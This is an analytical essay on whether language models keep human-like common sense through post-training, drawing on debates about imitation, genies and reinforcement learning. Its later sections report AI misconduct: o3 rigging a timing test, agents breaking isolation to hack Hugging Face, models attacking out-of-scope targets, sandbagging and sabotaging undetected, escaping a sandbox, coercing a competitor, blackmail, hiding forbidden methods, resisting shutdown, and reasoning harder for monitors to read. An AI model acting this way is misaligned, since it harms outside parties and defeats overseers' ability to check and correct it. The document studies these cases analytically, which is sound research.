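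Their explanation fits the results, and it makes "human-like" ambiguous. A user who wants advice on a quarrel probably prefers an assistant that is less vindictive than the average person. That assistant would count as a worse imitation of people in these experiments, even if it shows better moral common sense.

The experiments are also relevant to the idea that an assistant is a persona. Binz and colleagues added facts about each participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and education, but this hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's choices. Describing a writer can change what a model writes, as the "Professor Smith" experiments showed, but it may not make the model imitate a particular person accurately.

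### Training on human choices

Post-training doesn't have to make models less like people. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presented a model of the same name as a foundation model of human cognition. Centaur is an existing language model trained further on Psych-101, a smaller forerunner of Psych-201 with about 60,000 participants. In the later study, it predicted people better on tasks outside its training set, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This shows that the type of post-training matters, but not how human-like a model is by default, since Centaur learned directly from people's choices in experiments.

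*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compared assistants' answers to ordinary questions with people's answers, and found that the assistants' were longer and less varied. Further next-token training on human answers brought length and variety closer to the human level, even on questions from a different website. Training the models to prefer human answers to their own had smaller and less consistent effects. This is probably because preference training only favours a human answer over the model's, while next-token training pushes the model to match how often people give each answer.

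Critics of Centaur don't think predicting behaviour amounts to modelling the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur provides no mechanism of thought and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not humans produced it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

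These objections count strongly against the claim that Centaur explains cognition, but less against the imitation argument, which only requires models to act as people do.

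## Do models carry out instructions as people mean them?

Acting as people do includes acting on what a speaker means. A builder asked for a bird cage, for example, puts a top on it without being told to. Writers on AI safety used to fear that powerful machines would instead act like a literal genie, following the words of an instruction but not its meaning. Current assistants rarely do this with everyday requests, so some people think language models have refuted the worry. Others reply that the worry was never about machines misunderstanding instructions.

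### Genies, paperclips and boats

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a man in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. He owns an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless the outcome he specifies occurs. The device has no mind and doesn't accept instructions in English, so he gives it a photograph of his mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

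Yudkowsky imagines a man who asks a genie to rescue a woman from a building. The man doesn't think to forbid blowing up the building, because a human rescuer would never consider it. If he does rule out explosions, she may fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. He also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and anyone who might die saving her, and he would have to specify how much each of these matters. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the genie shares all the values behind it. McCarthy had the same trouble with exceptions to his rule about birds.

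In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used paperclips to illustrate that a machine far cleverer than people could have any goal. He then imagined well-meaning programmers making a mistake in its goals, so that it turned the earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. The mistake is in the machine's goals, not in how it understood a request. Bostrom even suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to help them work out what they really meant by a badly worded request.

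Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a machine that turns its sponsor into a "grinning idiot" because this best achieves its final goal of pleasing him. It may hide the plan until nobody can stop it, which makes sense only if it knows that people would object. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the book, responds to the objection that such a clever machine would know what its makers meant. It says the machine would know this but would not act on it, because its goal is to make people smile. Bostrom explains that the programmer's task is to turn an idea such as happiness into a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome.

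Real programs also exploited their scoring rules. In a boat-racing game, one learned to circle a small area and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Byrnes gives another example in *Foom & Doom 2*, a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. These programs learned by reinforcement, with only the score to guide them. They had never read about races and had no way to find out what one is for. Their behaviour shows how hard it is to write a good scoring rule, but not what a system would do if it knew what people wanted.

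### Why language models seemed to answer the worry

A language model asked for help with the burning building will presumably advise calling the fire brigade. The Outcome Pump's arithmetic helps to explain the difference. If r(x) is the chance that the device resets time after outcome x, the new probability of that outcome is:

p_new(x) = p_old(x) · (1 − r(x)) / Z

As before, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Yudkowsky's example, heads causes a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent of the time, so the odds of tails rise from even to 99:1. The formula for RLHF with a penalty has the same form, with an exponential of the reward in place of 1 − r(x).

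Suppose, with invented figures, that without the device firefighters had a 1 in 100 chance of rescuing the mother and an explosion had a 1 in a million chance of throwing her out. If the device is 100 million times as likely to let the explosion stand as the rescue, the explosion becomes 10,000 times as likely as the rescue. In the earlier RLHF example, training could multiply the odds by only about 41. Even if it rewarded the explosion and not the rescue, the rescue would still be about 240 times as likely as the explosion.

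The starting probabilities matter as much as the multiplier. The Outcome Pump's probabilities come from physics, regardless of the mother's welfare, while a language model's come from what people write. Hardly anyone who offers serious advice about a fire suggests blowing up the building, so the model starts with a low probability for that and for most of the other outcomes that the man could never have finished listing.

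This protection depends on gentle training. Byrnes describes RLHF as putting a thumb on the scale, and warns that if developers train a model too hard against the predictor of human approval, it finds answers that score highly but are nonsense, such as "bean" printed over and over. An optimist in a dialogue he invents points out that such a model is harmless, but the example still shows that a predictor of what people like can badly misjudge answers unlike those it learned from, even when it began as a language model.

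### Understanding and caring

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have made some prominent pessimists more hopeful. He had in mind Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Barnett accepts that they never expected an advanced AI to be unable to understand human values. He argues that they expected two other things to be hard:

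1. writing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does;
2. getting a machine to care about maximising that function.

Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to solving the first problem. Anyone can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and usually get a reasonable answer. Giving such answers goes beyond understanding human values, because a machine that understood them might lie about them or stay silent. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, but he says it generally does what users intend.

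Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of those values into the machine's preferences. In his view, getting them into its predictions helps only as much as good ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine.

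Much of the disagreement is about whether a machine that can state human values makes it easier to build one that acts on them. One participant pointed out that a short program could phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would call that a solution. Others answered that the stranger would be slower and less well informed than the machine, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and use everything the machine knows. This is a large practical advantage, but, as Yudkowsky argued, the machine would still have to act on the answer.

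A defender of MIRI's view expected caring to be harder to train into a machine than understanding. Training will correct false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to bad predictions, but a machine that is indifferent to people can still predict chemistry perfectly well. A critic replied that developers choose what training penalises, so they can penalise bad conduct as well as bad predictions. The defender answered that a machine with some unrelated goal might behave well because it believed this would serve the goal, and then there would be nothing for training to correct. This last argument shows that good conduct in training isn't proof of good aims, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often a machine would have one without the other.

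Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences without having any. The question is fair because a base model's predictions become its behaviour without a separate decision. A commenter who broadly shares Yudkowsky's view granted that current models do care about people's preferences. He thinks it is difficult to make powerful systems care robustly, meaning without competing aims, in new situations, and under much stronger optimisation. Whether a model cares robustly has observable consequences, unlike whether it "really" cares. For example, the commenter would become more hopeful if models resisted jailbreaks without extra filters.

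### What the pessimists had written

The older texts support each side on a different point. In a note added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky objects that people misrepresent it as a claim about what a superintelligence could not understand. The text supports him on this, because the Outcome Pump doesn't take English and so can't fail by misunderstanding it. He also writes that the example isn't about AI at all. That is true of the device, but it is an odd description of an essay about genies of increasing intelligence. A reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible to deny that the story is an AI parable.

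In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey had left many other things he cared about out of the broom's objective. Soares also said that the critical work lay both in designing a process for learning values and in connecting that process correctly to the machine's choices. Barnett is therefore right that MIRI regarded stating the objective as a serious problem in its own right.

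According to a reply on MIRI's side, the cauldron was meant to show that even small tasks are hard to turn into something a machine can safely maximise. A broom built to maximise the probability that the cauldron is full would always have a reason to add more water. But an opponent could point out, as the reply acknowledges, that developers now get models to do small, bounded tasks all the time. That counts against a general claim that training can't produce such behaviour, though MIRI can still answer that training will fail for machines whose plans people can't check.

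MIRI's technical agenda, also from 2017, describes a machine that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. It stated Yudkowsky's position years before GPT-4, warning that a system must pursue the intended goal as well as be clever enough to work it out. The agenda then calls it implausible to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks, and recommends that machines learn them. Pretraining has gone a long way towards teaching machines these intentions.

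In his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Bensinger asked why programmers couldn't simply tell a machine to become friendly once it was clever enough to know what the word meant. He answered that somebody would first have to turn the instruction into code. A developer can now type such an instruction into a prompt, and the model will usually act on something close to its ordinary meaning. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well so early.

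GPT-4 was evidence against part of what MIRI expected, but it did not settle the problem Yudkowsky considers central. A year after his post, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that people around 2015 had often imagined a machine following a slightly wrong goal to extremes, while language models usually do what the user meant. This version depends on how models carry out requests.

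### Could testing explain it instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give another reason to doubt the paperclip story, one that doesn't depend on models imitating human text. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a machine that takes instructions too literally should never be given important decisions.

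If they are right, developers' testing could explain some of the good sense of current assistants. A product that millions of people use has been through a lot of selection, so its behaviour isn't simply what pretraining produced. But testing mostly removes failures that are harmful and easy to notice. Several models that told people to walk to the car wash still passed, probably because bad advice about a dirty car does little harm.

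A system might also behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and say developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help detect it. They also expect that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period will more often be ineffective in the real world than dangerous. These are forecasts about how well developers will test models and how badly such agents will work, so later incidents can be evidence for or against them.

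### Guessing what a vague request means

Most requests leave something out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al., 2025) found that language models met requirements missing from the prompt 41.1 per cent of the time. Some requirements are preferences that a human contractor couldn't guess either, so this figure isn't a pass rate for common sense. But prompts that left requirements out were also twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. A person who understood the purpose of a request should be less sensitive to its wording.

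A sensible helper asks for clarification when a guess is risky. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents incomplete descriptions of the problems they had to fix. The models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, but when they did ask the user, they obtained important information and their results improved considerably.

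*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) reports a related weakness. Across six kinds of task, models' performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when a user revealed the task bit by bit instead of all at once. The models often made assumptions early, attempted a full solution, and then relied too heavily on it. People jump to conclusions too, and in much of the writing that models learn from, they answer a question without asking anything back. RLHF may strengthen the habit if the people comparing responses prefer an attempted answer to a clarifying question.

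None of these failures resembles the exploding building. When a model guesses wrong, it usually produces something another person might have wanted. These errors are evidence that models don't understand instructions as well as an attentive colleague does, but they are consistent with models basing their guesses on what people usually mean.

### A shop that was too kind

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers, with instructions to make a profit. It was too generous to its customers, whereas a genie that took those instructions literally would have cheated them.

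Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes. It also gave some items away and sold metal cubes at a loss. When somebody offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about 15 dollars online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

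Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. That is plausible, since an assistant should normally please its user, while a shopkeeper has to refuse some customers. Claudius understood the purpose of a shop well enough to agree with the criticism, but it didn't keep acting on that understanding with the friendly customers who came later.

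In *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking costs, and added another model as a manager. The business mostly stopped losing money, but the models still made naive decisions. They favored a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Many people don't know about that law, but Claudius also offered someone a security guard job at less than the California minimum wage, which an employer should check.

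Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, the improvement doesn't show how much common sense the newer models had gained. The employees also enjoyed testing the shop's limits, which ordinary customers might not do. Even so, the trials are useful evidence, because they lasted for weeks and the model had to work out which consideration mattered without multiple-choice answers to guide it.

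### Knowing better and doing it anyway

In more serious failures, a model can state what the user wants but doesn't do it. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster, and it altered the way the test measured time so that the program appeared fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

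The boat in the racing game couldn't have given that answer. o3 behaved, on a small scale, like the system Bensinger described, which knows what people meant and does something else. One reason for caution is that a model questioned afterwards may notice something it didn't consider during the task. That wouldn't excuse the conduct, though, because a person with common sense would have considered it.

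In an interview quoted by Prospect, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo claimed that current models tell blatant lies despite their instructions and training. An interview remark is weak evidence by itself. Byrnes also cites reports from heavy users that models trained to reason lie and cheat more than earlier ones, but it's impossible to tell from such reports how much of this is due to the training and how much to harder tasks.

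The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

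The test had asked the agents to hack, but attacking an outside company shows a lack of common sense, because hardly any professional tester would think such an assignment allowed it. The agents behaved as though the score mattered more than the reason for the test. The boat behaved similarly, but these agents were built on models trained on an enormous amount of human writing about permission, property and crime.

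In September, The Next Web reported results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the limits of its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off filters that OpenAI uses against such behaviour. This makes the result more relevant to the imitation argument, which concerns how a model acts without other restraints. Most runs did not end in such an attack, so the model did not behave this way consistently.

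Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to hold back a system that fails its tests, as OpenAI did here. The attack on Hugging Face is harder for them to explain, because the test itself harmed an outsider, and an agent able to break out of a test is dangerous before anyone has decided to trust it.

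### Which failures count against common sense by default?

A failure can come from not knowing what someone wants, from knowing and doing something else, or from cutting a corner as a person might. The cases fall roughly as follows:

| Case | Best description | Evidence against common sense by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat that circles for points | Misunderstanding | No, it never learned from human text |
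| Wrong guess at a vague request | Misunderstanding | Weak, since people also guess wrongly |
| Claudius's discounts | Understanding without compliance | Moderate, though helpfulness training may be the cause |
| o3 and the timer | Understanding without compliance, or corner-cutting | Strong for conduct, weak for knowledge |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Understanding without compliance, most likely | Strong for conduct |

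o3's cheating with the timer is the hardest case to classify, because people game measurements too. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Text about human life contains many such tricks, and excuses for them, so a model that imitated it faithfully would sometimes cheat. If o3 was copying a human habit, its behaviour fits the claim that models act like people. Some people find that claim reassuring, but this case is a reason to be less reassured, because human-like cheating doesn't help a user who wants a faster program.

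Researchers could help separate the two explanations by giving programmers and models the same tasks, time limits and scoring rules, then comparing how often they cheat. If both cheated equally often and in similar ways, imitation would be a reasonable explanation. If the models cheated far more, or continued when any employee would have stopped, something other than imitation would have to explain the difference. RLVR is the obvious candidate, since it can reward a successful trick in the same way as an honest solution.

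All the recent failures in the table come from models that had extensive post-training, so they can't show what pretraining alone would have produced. The natural comparison would be to run the same tasks on base models, but a base model would probably fail at most of them before it reached a point where it could cheat.

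## Will human-like common sense last as training changes?

Every assistant people now use began as an imitator of human text, and its developers added reinforcement afterwards. Byrnes doubts that anyone can get from there to superintelligence and keep the decency that came with the imitation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he sees two possible futures:

1. Language models continue to get most of their ability from imitation. They never get far beyond what people have written, and someone eventually builds superintelligence from a different kind of AI.
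2. Someone modifies language models so that they do get far beyond what people have written.

Byrnes argues that in either future, the resulting system has to rely on consequentialist search, which is ruthless by default. He expects the first but says it hardly matters which one happens.

He uses "ruthless" to mean that the system will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its aims, and won't care who gets hurt. A search for high-scoring actions doesn't distinguish between meeting an objective and exploiting a gap in it, so "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". As evidence, he cites the experience of researchers in the 2010s with programs that learned from a score alone and behaved like the boat that circled for points. He is happy for such programs to play chess or design chips.

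### The sealed box

In Byrnes's dialogue, the optimist objects that people, like language models, don't get far beyond their training data, since even a leading expert usually goes only one small step further than others have. Byrnes replies that humanity as a whole has gone a very long way, inventing language, science and industry with the same kind of brain people had in Pleistocene Africa and without anyone supplying the training data.

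Byrnes turns this into a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People have produced new sciences and technologies since 30,000 BC, but Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not do the same in the box.

The models would have to store their discoveries in either the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time, or the weights. Byrnes expects models to get lost in whole new fields of knowledge that appear only in the context window. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that developers currently freeze the weights before release, so a deployed model learns nothing from its conversations. For the models in the box to store discoveries in their weights,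 the weights would have to keep changing.

Training would then need a way to select which new ideas to keep. If the models trained on whatever seemed right to them, they would also train on their mistakes, become more confident in them and build on them in the next round. Byrnes concludes that the selection has to depend on results, and that over centuries this selection will determine nearly everything the models do.

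Suppose pretraining counts as one unit of training and each century in the box adds another. After thirty centuries, human text would make up about 3 per cent of the models' training. One commenter proposed continuing character training, which teaches a model the traits its developers want, throughout this period, and thought it more than 50 per cent likely that this kind of training would keep AI systems nice. If it took up a tenth of each century's training, it would still make up about a tenth of the total after three hundred centuries. But a tenth of the training doesn't necessarily have a tenth of the influence, and nobody knows whether it would be enough to keep a model's character stable despite the rest of the training.

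Whether selecting by results leads to ruthlessness also depends on which results are selected for. A mathematician who throws away a failed proof is selecting by results, and so is a program that trains a model only on proofs that pass a checker, but neither kind of selection rewards deceiving anyone. The argument is stronger for a task such as running a company, where the result depends on other people and deceiving them can improve it.

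### Could a model imitate learning itself?

The commenter who called such models poor imitations of people also asked whether imitation could capture both how people invent things and the social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes answers in a follow-up essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, and in the discussion under it.

Byrnes proposes testing a model trained on text with no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices and vectors) or anything that derives from it. The model would be given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked tricky questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that it will fail.

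His reason is the way the network processes text. Before it writes each token, a model passes its context through a fixed number of layers, each of which builds on the one before. Byrnes thinks the chain of new ideas is too long to work through in that many layers. To understand eigenvectors, for example, someone first has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, what a matrix is. A student with the same books might need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and she would come to understand sentences that baffled her at first.

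The main reply is that a model can write down what it works out in its last layers, and its first layers can later start from those notes. Reinforcement learning could even teach it to write explanations suited to how it reads. Byrnes answers that notes are like extra textbook pages, which the model still has to understand from scratch for every token. His critic accepts that current models would fail the test but thinks later ones might pass. The critic also doubts that the test matters much for automating AI research, where a lot of useful work needs few new concepts.

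Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote, and one of its assumptions may no longer hold. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's use of "recurrent depth" in GPT-6 Astra, which lets the model pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a word. The model can therefore take more steps in sequence than it has layers, although its weights still don't change.

Another suggestion in the discussion was to let a model learn something new in its context window and then train its weights on the result. Byrnes replies that the learning would then come from the program that runs the training, not from imitation. His reply defends the claim in his title, but it also allows for a system that begins as an imitator and keeps learning in small steps. Whether such a system turns ruthless depends on what the steps reward, so the argument about imitation isn't enough to predict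 the outcome.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If they are right, Byrnes's first future becomes less likely and his second matters more.

### People also search for outcomes

Several commenters objected to the second half of the argument, pointing out that people plan for outcomes well enough to have built a civilisation, yet most people aren't ruthless.

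Byrnes agrees that people care about each other for its own sake. He imagines an elderly woman snowed in with her dying daughter, in a situation where nobody will ever find out what she does. He expects more than 90 per cent of people in her position to comfort the daughter rather than do the dishes or torture her out of curiosity. But he attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system, and says nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into a machine. He works on this problem and thinks a solution probably exists, but he isn't certain because a kind character might also require growing up in a human body, among people, at human speed.

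An optimist can answer that pretraining has already supplied a substitute. If a model has picked up something like social instincts from text, it might use them to judge what it learns later, as people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values. The two sides disagree about whether what the model absorbed from text would last. Byrnes accepts that current models aren't ruthless, but he expects a long search for results to gradually erase it.

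He also argues that reinforcement gives kindness no advantage. Whenever a kind act gets a high score, a ruthless system can detect this and do the same, then stop being kind when unkindness scores higher. A commenter replied that someone who only pretended to love his friends would have to keep two stories straight and would probably end up with fewer close friends. Pretending would be even harder for an AI system, because developers can inspect its internal state and rerun the same situation many times.

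Byrnes thinks that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people do it whenever they talk about a television character and then about the actor. He also warns that if developers inspect a model, find signs of scheming, and train it until those signs disappear, they may have taught it to hide them. The commenter is right that deception is harder when overseers are good at detecting it. But the outcome then depends on whether oversight improves as fast as the models do, which is less reassuring than having a model that isn't inclined to deceive.

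### The case that imitators are safe

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind fear long-term planners much as Byrnes does, but they defend imitation. Their paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, begins by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, so an advanced imitator should not behave this way.

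Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that something inside an imitator might take over anyway. One is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a person would", so a model might learn the first from examples of the second. Cohen and Hutter find it odd that a system could be clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell these two ideas apart. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't first seize the world's resources to make sure it turns out well.

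Another argument concerns a hidden agent inside the model with its own aims. The agent would let the model imitate people well during training, so that training doesn't change the agent, and would act on its aims later. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent's only useful job during training would be to approve the imitator's output, which takes no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to repurpose the agent's part of the network to improve the predictions. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

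They also consider a model that comes to believe it is writing a story about a superintelligence that conquers the world. The model would imitate a human author, and human authors can't write a plan that would actually work.

Cohen and Hutter's argument is convincing for a system that only imitates, but Byrnes doesn't fear such a system either. The argument is much less reassuring about assistants that have also had extensive reinforcement learning. It also relies on a historical record in which nobody could copy himself. Byrnes mentions that Stalin, with a single human mind, gained dictatorial control over 200 million people. A faithful imitation of a man like that, running as a million copies, might do enormous damage without departing from human behaviour.

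### Human-like and unsafe

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues more broadly that models trained to imitate human text should, by default, end up partly aligned with human values. People's writing is full of promises, accusations, justifications and excuses, and a model can't predict it well without learning that a promise binds the speaker or that an accusation calls for an answer. The essay suggests that a system can't master language while staying indifferent to such norms, because the meaning of words depends on how people use them. Post-training then brings out the helpful part of what the model has already learned.

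It is doubtful that mastering a concept leads to caring about it, since a successful fraudster understands very well what a promise is. But according to the essay, models "inherit all of us", including our bad conduct. Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. The essay reports that Mythos broke out of a restricted environment during testing and posted details of how it did so on obscure public websites. When another model rejected its code, Mythos tried to attack that model. In a business simulation, it made a competitor dependent on it as a customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to control prices. In rare cases, it found an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection.

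Cosmos Institute compares this to what a desperate professional might do. An Anthropic experiment supports the comparison. Researchers found a pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal state that corresponds to desperation, and strengthening it made the model resort to blackmail more often in a test. Anthropic traces such patterns mostly to pretraining.

If the comparison is right, familiar remedies such as better supervision and rewards for admitting failure may help. But people have misbehaved in so many ways that almost any misconduct by a model resembles something a person has done. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence unless someone specifies beforehand what would count as inhuman. Knowing that a model acted like a stressed employee also does little to help a company whose systems the model has broken into.

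Human-likeness may even get in the way of safety. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, pointed out that people don't usually let others shut them down or brainwash them. Developers want to be able to switch off and retrain AI systems, and a system with a human-like character might react to this as a person would, although no person has ever been in its position.

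### Safe without being human-like

Carlsmith was mainly arguing against a different fear, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, that the world these systems want most will be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent system will get what it wants. Carlsmith thinks the strange drives are plausible, though less likely because of pretraining on human text, but he denies that disaster follows from them.

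His analogy is a program that classifies images. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that the program labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The program doesn't process images as people do, yet it works well on most new pictures. Similarly, an AI system with strange motives will behave strangely in some situations, but those may not be the important ones, and the behaviour may not involve seizing power.

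On this view, an assistant has to follow instructions safely, and refuse some of them, without resisting correction. It doesn't need values good enough for a ruler of the universe. Carlsmith compares this to an honest person who won't tell a lie even if refusing will lead her to tell five later. She rejects lying as a kind of action, rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Someone with a slightly different idea of honesty might be just as safe to deal with.

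An audience member raised the difficulty that matters most for Byrnes's argument, which is that two people who agree about every ordinary choice will find bizarre options on which they disagree completely if each searches very hard for the best possible one. Carlsmith accepted that intense search is a reason for fear, and that a system pursuing a long-term goal may find ways around a prohibition. He hopes that prohibitions on kinds of action will hold up better than goals do, but calls this an open question.

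He also said that nobody had yet seen a model reason that it was an alien and should therefore take over. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents seemed mostly focused on how their test was scored, so the attack doesn't fit that description. But it shows that a model can behave badly in an important situation without any grand plan.

### Signs of drift

If reinforcement learning pulls models away from human ways of thinking, the change may show first in their reasoning text (the chain of thought). RLVR usually scores only the answer, not the words that led to it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that developers penalize a model for moving away from its base model, partly to prevent its language from drifting, but some projects have dropped this penalty.

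In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published a paper on scheming that contains examples of drift. In one transcript that Carlsmith quotes, a model considering whether to cheat on a task repeatedly writes phrases such as "they parted disclaim marinade". Between these phrases, it reasons quite clearly that someone may be watching but can't see its thoughts. Carlsmith thinks the transcript can reasonably give the impression of an alien mind that might betray you, though he is unsure what the text means.

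Oddly worded reasoning text doesn't necessarily mean that a model is thinking oddly, because the text may have little effect on its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that RLVR can improve a model's answers without producing reasoning text that affects the answer or lets a reader check it. On the tasks where this happened, training the model to answer without any reasoning text brought similar gains. When supervised training came first, RLVR improved the reasoning text in both respects.

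The most recent evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and sometimes its sabotage also went undetected. The model's documentation describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

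Fortune adds that part of Astra's reasoning isn't in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first report of this had caused undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the new design.

Astra still behaves better than its predecessor by OpenAI's own measurements. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. Part of that drop could come from reasoning that reveals less, to the extent that the flags depend on reading it. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and most of the worrying results come from tests in which it was told to evade the monitors. A model can therefore become harder to read without behaving worse, at least for one generation.

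Measurements of models' behavior suggest a slow drift away from human behavior. Binz and colleagues found that the gap between base and post-trained models grew even as the base models improved. They also report that training models to process images made them less like people, by 0.07 standard deviations on average, about half the effect of training them to reason. They cite earlier research in which post-training made models' writing less human-like and their predictions of people's reading times less accurate.

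These studies compare models before and after training, and most of their experiments don't test everyday good sense. A model can also become less human-like in ways that users welcome, as with the grudges in Shapira and colleagues' games.

### Where the predictions differ

Byrnes and his critics expect similar behaviour from today's models, so only a few results would separate them. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes named three that would leave him confused, though not necessarily convinced that he was wrong. The first three rows below include two of these:

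| Possible result | Byrnes | His critics |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only by reinforcement, with no human text, behaves decently | Would "definitely" be confused | Cosmos Institute would also be surprised if this were as easy as with a language model |
| Reasoning text becomes unreadable in any language, but conduct stays decent | Would "probably" be confused | Carlsmith's view allows for it |
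| A model extends linear algebra after meeting it only in its context window | Predicts failure | Some expect later models to succeed |
| A model learns for years, with continued character training, and stays kind | Expects the kindness to wear away | One commenter thinks it more likely than not |
| Serious misconduct in new models still looks like human corner-cutting | Expects this only while imitation dominates | Would fit Cosmos Institute's view, though its essay doesn't predict that the pattern will last |

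The first row doesn't distinguish Byrnes's view from Cosmos Institute's, because both attribute current models' good behaviour to human text. Astra comes closer to testing the second row, but it doesn't meet Byrnes's condition because part of its reasoning is still in ordinary language.

Byrnes's third result would be a model that finds answers its base model has only around a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing, however cleverly researchers sample from the base model. He says this would only "maybe" confuse him. The result is relevant to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, improving greatly on the base model can take exponentially many rewarded attempts.

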